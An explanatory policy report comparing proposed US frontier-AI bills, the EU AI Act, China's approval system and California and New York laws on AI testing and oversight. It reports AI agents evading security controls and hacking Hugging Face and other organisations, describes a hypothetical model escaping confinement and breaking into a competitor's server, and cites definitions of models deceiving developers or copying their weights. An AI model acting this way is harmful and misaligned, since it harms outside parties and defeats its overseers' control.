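The current House bills grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published with four colleagues on 4 June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, called it the best attempt so far to design a federal framework for frontier AI, though neither sponsor seemed to have their party leaders' backing. Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos moved her to support the draft.

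Under the draft, independent verification organisations would do the testing. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner compared their work to "an independent crash test of the products themselves", because they would examine the models and not just whether a company had kept its promises. CAISI would set the acceptable level of risk with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. The verifiers would monitor risk continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. Only a court could block a model, at the request of an attorney general.

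CAISI would get $100 million a year for this work, nearly seven times its current $15 million, and could pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale allows, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft would have barred state rules for model development for three years but left states most of their authority over how businesses deploy AI and sell it to consumers.

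Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. The bill would set duties according to the size of the developer, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and write the rules, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers and set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. Each company would still write its own framework within those requirements.

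The July bill would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model without going to court first. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes emergency orders the Secretary could issue to suspend or restrict a model, even when only the company's own staff were using it. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). This definition would exclude harm spread across separate incidents, such as a chatbot encouraging a hundred teenagers to harm themselves, one at a time over a year.

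Companies would have to report much smaller problems. A "critical safety incident" need not cause any harm. It includes the theft of a model's weights and a loss of control. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about the July bill, notes that the deadline for reports fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. It also observes that the government would learn about many incidents but could act only on large ones. Drug regulators similarly collect reports of minor side effects because a cluster of them can reveal a serious problem early. But the FDA can also act on those reports before anyone has shown a risk of mass casualties.

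The July bill restricted the states less than the draft had, but it would still have stopped them from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, auditing and incident reporting. In an endorsement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the narrower restriction and the strong auditing provisions.

By early December Trahan had revised the bill again. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised FRONTIER Act would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department a system of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. Unlike the July bill, this version leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of it, although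 Trahan has said she is still talking to him. He had presented the July bill partly as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, so leaving those laws in place removed one of his reasons for supporting the bill.

If a regulator could block models without a binding standard, a company that disagreed with an order could ask which rule its model had broken, and the regulator would have to show case by case that the model was dangerous. But while the science is immature, this approach has the advantage that the regulator wouldn't have to write today's doubtful tests into law.

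### The MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the closest of the three current bills to drug approval. The new Commerce regulator would have to approve an advanced model before it could go on sale, and would rely on independent verification organisations to test it.

Hashim and his colleagues note that this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Companies already wait for the government's agreement under the administration's nominally voluntary reviews, as the Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In August, Schiff and four other Democratic senators criticised the "opaque standards" of those reviews in a letter published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). A statutory licence would give developers some protection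 that an informal one does not, because they could read the criteria in advance and American courts can generally overturn an agency's arbitrary refusal. Companies that already have to ask permission might therefore prefer a formal licence.

If the approval requirement begins only when a company wants to offer the model to others, it does not cover internal deployment. The Hawley and Blumenthal proposal has the same gap.

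### The SAFE AI Act draft

Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published the outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft in early December. Hashim and colleagues, whose newsletter generally favours strong rules, judge it the toughest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

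Under the draft, CAISI could also require companies to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, and to maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs would be much easier to enforce than limits on capabilities. An inspector can count chips and hours of computation, but researchers have no agreed unit for capability, and a model can improve suddenly at one task while barely changing at others. A company would also learn that it had broken a capability limit only after training the model.

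Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer was careless, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the company and even its engineers can't fully explain what the model did. A rule that attaches liability to the model's action could spare the victim much of that work. A lawyer told Newsweek that in an incident this year, hundreds of AI agents coordinated, got around security controls and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The rule would help victims like Hugging Face, which had not bought the product or agreed to its terms.

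Violations would bring civil penalties rather than the 20-year prison terms in Sanders's bill. The sponsors call their proposal a "floor" that states can build on.

The table includes the June and July proposals because people still often cite them as if they were the current ones.

| Proposal | Who tests | Against what standard | Who can stop a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Independent verification organisations | A level of acceptable risk that CAISI sets with other agencies and experts | A court, at an attorney general's request | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
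| FRONTIER Act (July) | Licensed verification organisations | The developer's own framework, subject to federal minimum requirements | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Bars new state laws on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard | The government, if the model is dangerous | Leaves stronger laws in place |
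| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The conditions for a federal licence | The regulator, by withholding approval | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Safety standards that the government sets | The Commerce Secretary | Leaves stronger laws in place |

Unless Congress acts within weeks, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their legislation in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

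### One model under the SAFE AI Act draft

Suppose the next Congress passed the draft unchanged on 1 March 2027, when a company was about to train a model called Heron. Most of the Act's measures would begin 18 months later, in September 2028. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost from the start, but no evaluator would have to test Heron before its developer used or sold it. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the government would first have to hire evaluators and write standards.

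If the company instead trained Heron in late 2028, the law would affect the project from the beginning. The company would already have a safety framework, and CAISI might have limited how much computation the company could add in a year. When managers gave notice of the training run, the evaluators in the building could check the plan against that limit and prepare their tests.

Once training ended, the company's engineers would want to use Heron to write software, but the evaluators would have to test it first. Suppose Heron escaped from its isolated computer in 2 out of 50 attempts. The wording of the government's standard would then matter as much as the evaluators' right to be on site. If the standard allowed no escapes, the company would have to improve either the model or its confinement and repeat the test. If the standard referred only to "adequate" safeguards, the evaluators and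 the company would probably spend weeks arguing over whether a 4% escape rate was adequate.

With that solved, the engineers could have Heron work on its own successor, but only with the human oversight CAISI specified. For example, a rule might require a person to approve each new training experiment. Heron could propose and write the experiments, but waiting for approval would limit how fast it ran them.

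Evaluators would test Heron again before its public release, because customers would use it with different safeguards and tools, and some would try to misuse it. The results would go to the Commerce Secretary. Under the MONITOR Act, Heron could not be released until the regulator approved it. The SAFE draft seems to combine a standard that Heron must meet with a power to block its release, so if the Secretary did nothing, a model that met the standard could be released.

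Suppose that, six months after release, a customer asked Heron to find a cheaper supplier, and it broke into a competitor's server to read the price list. The developer would report the incident, and the competitor could claim damages even though nobody had intended the break-in. If Heron began doing this widely and the danger was serious and immediate, the Secretary could order the company to stop it. The order would work only if the company had kept the weights on its own servers.

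### Kill switches, a duty of care and resident auditors

Other proposals would adopt parts of this system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The July FRONTIER Act was introduced the same day. The Department of Homeland Security could use the Kill Switch Act's shutdown power only in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This power is more like recalling a drug than approving one. To use it in time, the department would need tests or incident reports from others.

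In September, a group of senators was negotiating a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care generally requires reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Courts usually apply it after something has gone wrong, so they can consider what the developer knew and did, but this helps little if the harm is irreversible. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Three months later, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

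California legislators' December package of AI safety bills includes a plan to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the legislature will start work on the package in earnest on 4 January 2027. Many frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so the state could put auditors in their offices without waiting for Congress.

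Anthropic's draft bill shows how much a power to block models depends on the conditions for using it. The company confirmed in October that it had shown the draft to members of Congress. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The July FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds but requires a "material" risk, which is much easier to show than an "imminent" one. A regulator might have good evidence that a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen but be unable to show that anyone was about to try.

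Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism.

### Would a licence protect the largest companies?

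Sceptics have distrusted AI licensing since Altman proposed it in 2023, because the companies that ask for regulation are often the ones best able to afford it. Companies have continued to ask for regulation. Newsweek reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in December that governments would need to define "the safe frontier for AI development" in law in 2027. Schiff is glad that the biggest companies are "clamoring for regulation".

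Drug regulation partly supports this suspicion. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year, with little benefit to patients. Later researchers attributed part of the fall to other causes, but few doubt that approval is slow and expensive. A delay also costs a newcomer more, because an established AI company can earn money from its older models while a new one waits for approval, whereas a start-up may have nothing else to sell.

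The sponsors answer by exempting small developers. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the July FRONTIER Act, said it focused on a "handful of companies". For those companies, the cost of testing is probably a minor obstacle. If a training run costs $500 million, a $5 million evaluation adds 1%, and the cost of computing keeps out far more competitors than the evaluation does. This answer is fairly convincing as long as the thresholds cover only frontier models. It becomes weaker as the cost of reaching a given capability falls, because legislators then have to choose between leaving dangerous models unregulated and requiring licences from much smaller firms.

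Exemptions based on revenue can also miss developers like SSI (Safe Superintelligence), which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as valued at $32 billion. Such a company can raise billions of dollars to build a very powerful model before it earns much from customers.

The standards may favour incumbents more than the fees do. If regulators learn what a safe model looks like from the few companies they work with every day, they may write those companies' methods into the rules. A newcomer with a different and perhaps safer design would then have to argue for an exception. Embedding evaluators in the largest laboratories could make this worse.

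### Who should employ the testers?

The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts use private verifiers, while the SAFE draft uses government employees. The usual objection to private auditors is that they depend on the companies they audit. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators so long as the payment did not depend on the results. This condition prevents the most obvious kind of bribe, but an auditor who finds too many faults can still lose next year's contract. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid Enron's debts until the company collapsed the following year.

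Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. Checking an emission reading is far easier than checking a judgement about an AI model's intentions, but random assignment and central payment would be easy to copy.

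The July FRONTIER Act relied on other safeguards. The Under Secretary would license the verifiers, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the audit industry was still independent of the AI industry. The report might expose a loss of independence, but auditors would still have a reason to please their clients.

Government testers do not have to win contracts, but they can be short of money and exposed to political pressure. CAISI's current budget of $15 million would pay for about 50 people at $300,000 each, with nothing left for computing, and AI companies can pay good evaluators far more. An administration could also press its own employees to pass a favoured company's model or to delay a critic's. Private verifiers with several clients might be somewhat better protected from that pressure.

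Putting testers in the company's offices helps them see what is happening but does not make them independent. The US aviation regulator authorised Boeing employees to do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, investigators for the House of Representatives found that some of these employees had failed to pass on safety concerns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, stations its own employees as resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and normally reassigns them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

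The drug industry also pays for its own oversight, through fees that cover most of the FDA's drug review costs. The arrangement has critics, but a company that dislikes the FDA's decision cannot hire a different reviewer. Private AI verifiers could be nearly as independent if the regulator chose which one examined each model. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has already told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, so companies may have picked their own auditors well before Congress decides who should choose them.

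## Testing and monitoring duties already in law

The EU, China, California and New York have binding rules on testing or monitoring AI, but only China requires companies to get official approval before they launch a chatbot. The EU lets most companies check their own products, while California and New York mainly require the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents.

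### What the EU forbids

The EU AI Act bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database. A violation can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The EU added it through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus. A company breaks the rule if it releases a system whose purpose is to make such images, or one that foreseeably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The same model can be legal before release, since the regulation's preamble explains that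 the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" involved.

The Act does not apply to models that exist solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, according to the text published by ETO, a technology observatory at Georgetown University. Sanders's bill, by contrast, would forbid anyone even to possess a prohibited system.

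The Act's other duties take effect in stages. The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 16 months for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and by a year for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
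| 2 December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in sensitive areas |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

According to the preamble, the rules were delayed because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities that would enforce the rules were ready on time. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025. The standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. For example, the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, but how a company can measure and demonstrate it is left to the standards.

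### A hiring tool under the AI Act

Suppose a Dutch company plans to start selling Tamis, a program that ranks job applicants' CVs, in early 2028. CV-sorting software is on the Act's high-risk list, so the company, as the provider, would have to complete several steps first.

The company would first list the risks of using Tamis as intended and of foreseeable misuse. If Tamis learned from a client's past hiring decisions, it might mark down candidates with career gaps, which would hurt more women than men. An employer might also reject everyone below a certain rank without reading their CVs. The company would have to reduce these risks through design where it could, and warn employers about the rest.

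The company's own engineers would then test Tamis. The law requires them to use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the product's purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 9*. For instance, they might decide that women must reach the shortlist at at least 95% of the rate for equally qualified men. The Act leaves this figure to the company, and the main constraint is that the company must choose it before seeing the results. To look for bias against ethnic minorities, the engineers could use data on applicants' ethnicity, but only under strict safeguards and if other data would not be adequate.

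The company would record the design, training data, test results and arrangements for human oversight in a technical file. It would then carry out a conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that its product meets the legal requirements. For hiring tools, the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control", which involves no outside body. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its quality management system, compares the technical file with the Act's requirements, and verifies its design and development process. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark, and enters Tamis in an EU database.

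Among the sensitive uses on the list, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Their providers can still do the assessment themselves if they fully apply the official standards. The Commission could later extend outside assessment to hiring tools, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified assessors. The Commission's guidelines treat reading applicants' emotions from video interviews as a prohibited use, so adding that feature to a hiring tool would not trigger outside assessment.

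Once Tamis was on sale, employers using it would have to assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about its use. A city council would also have to assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it, but an ordinary private employer would not. The Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

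Suppose an employer discovered that Tamis had been ranking applicants over 50 lower because of their age. A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, including the ban on age discrimination at work, counts as a serious incident even if nobody is physically injured. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report such an incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is two days if the breach is widespread across several countries, and ten days if someone dies. The provider must also investigate, and it may not retrain Tamis or otherwise alter it in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authorities.

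The national authority would inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights and would have seven days to take appropriate measures. These can include a recall, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A rejected applicant could separately ask the employer for an explanation.

This procedure resembles reporting drug side effects, but discrimination is harder to notice than an illness. A 55-year-old who hears nothing after applying for a job cannot see how the program ranked younger applicants. The provider must monitor Tamis after sale, but dozens of employers may hold the useful data. The 15 days begin only when someone has spotted the pattern.

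The company could also avoid most of these duties by releasing Tamis in November 2027. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by a deadline in 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged tool indefinitely. The exemption spares companies from reassessing old products, but it also gives them a reason to release new ones early and avoid changing them.

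### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what a system is for, so they do not suit a model that people can use for almost anything. The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. They do not need the European Commission's approval before releasing a model.

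The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. It is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

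Under the Code, a company writes a framework that sets in advance how much risk it will accept. It then tests each model and sends the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It should normally use independent outside evaluators, but it can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find qualified ones. The company has five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights.

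The developer of a frontier model thus has much the same freedom as the provider of Tamis to choose its own limit, test against it and judge the result, although the AI Office can challenge that judgement. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results itself.

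### What the AI Office has done since August

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model directly and restrict its sale, and a company that breaks the rules can face a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €20 billion in annual sales, 3% would be €600 million.

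The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

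In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic model also broke into three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them further requests. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

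Any investigation would have to deal with the Act's research exemption, which covers only the work before a model reaches the market. Legal experts doubt that the Act applies because both incidents happened during testing. The sources behind the Bloomberg report thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would have a stronger case if a company was already selling the same model. The Act does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, but that provision is meant for deliberate trials of a product and is a poor fit for an accidental escape. The exemption makes sense for a prototype that stays in the laboratory, but these models attacked outsiders before anyone had approved them for sale.

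Enforcement also depends on staff. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). National governments will supervise most high-risk systems, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would act as their contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

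### China's pass marks

China has had something much closer to an approval system since August 2023. Its Interim Measures for generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, but not to models that a company uses only internally. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file their service with the Cyberspace Administration of China if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers nearly any chatbot.

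A technical document of February 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in November 2025, gives the numbers that the EU Act leaves out:

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
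| Questions the model should refuse | Drawn from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | Drawn from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The questions cover 31 risks. Some, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and incitement to terrorism, would be familiar to a European regulator. Others concern political control, including incitement to subvert state power and damage to the country's image. The last test in the table prevents companies from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. It includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, which the model must answer.

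The provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone else. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, along with its question bank, its list of forbidden keywords and accounts that officials can use to test the service. The national office then reviews the application. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process, and by 1 November 2025 the total was 611. Another 306 products had gone through a simpler local registration for products that use a model already on file.

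These figures are good evidence that a government can require approval without stopping its AI industry, since the number of approved services doubled in ten months. They are weaker evidence that the American approval bills would work as smoothly. Chinese officials have a list of unacceptable outputs, and anyone who knows the list can mark an answer in seconds. None of the 31 categories covers whether a model can break into a server or escape from a test, and testing for those abilities takes much more than reading a chatbot's answer. A service can also fail 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass, which may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers but not for severe harms, such as instructions on making a pathogen.

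### Why California vetoed SB 1047

California came close to enacting a stricter law in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Before training a model, developers would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and let the attorney general sue.

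SB 1047 would have required developers to decide, under threat of a lawsuit, whether a model's risk was reasonable. It would not have created a licensing system, because no official would have approved models in advance. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Developers of open-weight models were especially worried about being held responsible for what strangers did with modified copies. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

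Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Besides his warning about small models, he objected that the bill ignored how people used a system, so it would apply strict standards to a large model doing basic tasks and none to a smaller one making critical decisions. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do, but agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

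Newsom's point about small models is correct, but it is an argument for a broader law. He still signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The larger difference is that SB 53, unlike the vetoed bill, does not ban the release of a dangerous model. SB 53 followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom had set up after the veto, which favoured transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

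### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, when they use outside evaluators, and how they protect their model weights. They must publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal deployment, which few other laws cover. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

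A company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow, and loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurts nobody, as in the Hugging Face case, counts only in limited circumstances. One is when the model got around controls by deceiving its developer, as in the July FRONTIER Act. Under the EU's Code, by contrast, a serious cyberattack is enough.

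New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's first version, passed in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the text closer to California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, less time than California allows. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

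Both laws turn a company's voluntary promises into legal duties, so compliance can depend on how the company worded those promises. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied because the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, but it admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Because a company writes the framework it must follow, it has a reason to make the next version vaguer.

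### Evidence on compliance

Nobody can yet tell whether these laws have made frontier AI safer. California's emergency office is due to start publishing anonymised summaries of incidents in January 2027, and the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems have not yet taken effect. The best evidence on compliance comes from an older, much narrower law on hiring tools.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision. Each employer judges whether its own tool does so, so an outsider cannot tell whether an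 employer that posts nothing is exempt or ignoring the law.

In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city department responsible for enforcement had looked at 32 companies and found one possible violation. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17.

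## The case for requiring explanations of AI decisions

New York City's bias audits show how a hiring tool treats groups of applicants, but a jobseeker who reads one still can't find out why the tool ranked them low. A duty to explain decisions would entitle them to the reasons. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, when they relied on a loan officer's judgment or a printed scorecard. The duty is harder to meet when the lender uses a model that its own staff cannot interpret.

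### Why supporters want reasons

Lawyers usually argue first that people need explanations to exercise their right to contest a decision. In 2016 New York's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, after the COMPAS program rated him a high risk. According to the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, he found a wrong answer on the questionnaire behind the rating, but he could not show that it had affected the rating because the company that sold COMPAS kept its formula secret. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that an explanation can also show people what to change before they apply again.

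Explanations can expose errors that affect many people at once. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Citron, describes how programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the software that decided who received public benefits in Colorado. The software made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions between 2004 and 2007. Citron wanted such systems to record the rules behind each decision, so that a claimant's lawyer who saw a rule that did not exist in law could challenge it for everyone it affected.

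Discrimination is hard to spot in a single case because it shows up in comparisons between people. When Congress strengthened the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, the Senate's banking committee argued that lenders would discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain their decisions. That reasoning applies better to a prejudiced loan officer than to a trained model, which can pick up a bias nobody intended. Still, a company that has to give reasons must look at what its model relies on, and a regulator can compare the reasons the company gives to different groups.

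Another argument is that requiring explanations helps hold people responsible, because a manager who has to state the reasons for a refusal can't easily blame the computer for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that people were using computers as scapegoats for decisions that somebody should answer for. Floridi and colleagues made responsibility half of their definition of explicability.

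The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need to understand the rules institutions apply to them so that they can plan their lives and speak up for their own interests. On this view, a lender owes an applicant reasons for refusing a loan even if the refusal was correct and an appeal would fail. The argument is most convincing for employers, banks and public offices, which people can't realistically avoid.

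### A refused loan, explained in two ways

Suppose a lender uses this formula, with both amounts in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores at least 10:

score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt

An applicant who earns €30,000 and owes €10,000 scores 15 − 8 = 7, so the lender refuses the loan.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the applicant's data that would have changed the result. This applicant is 3 points short. Every extra €1,000 of income adds 0.5 points, so an income of €36,000 would have been enough. Every €1,000 less in debt adds 0.8 points, so a debt of €6,250 would also have been enough.

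An attribution compares the applicant with a reference case and divides the difference in score among the inputs. Suppose the average applicant earns €40,000, owes €5,000 and therefore scores 16. The refused applicant scores 9 points lower. Lower income accounts for 5 of those points (0.5 × 10) and higher debt for the other 4 (0.8 × 5).

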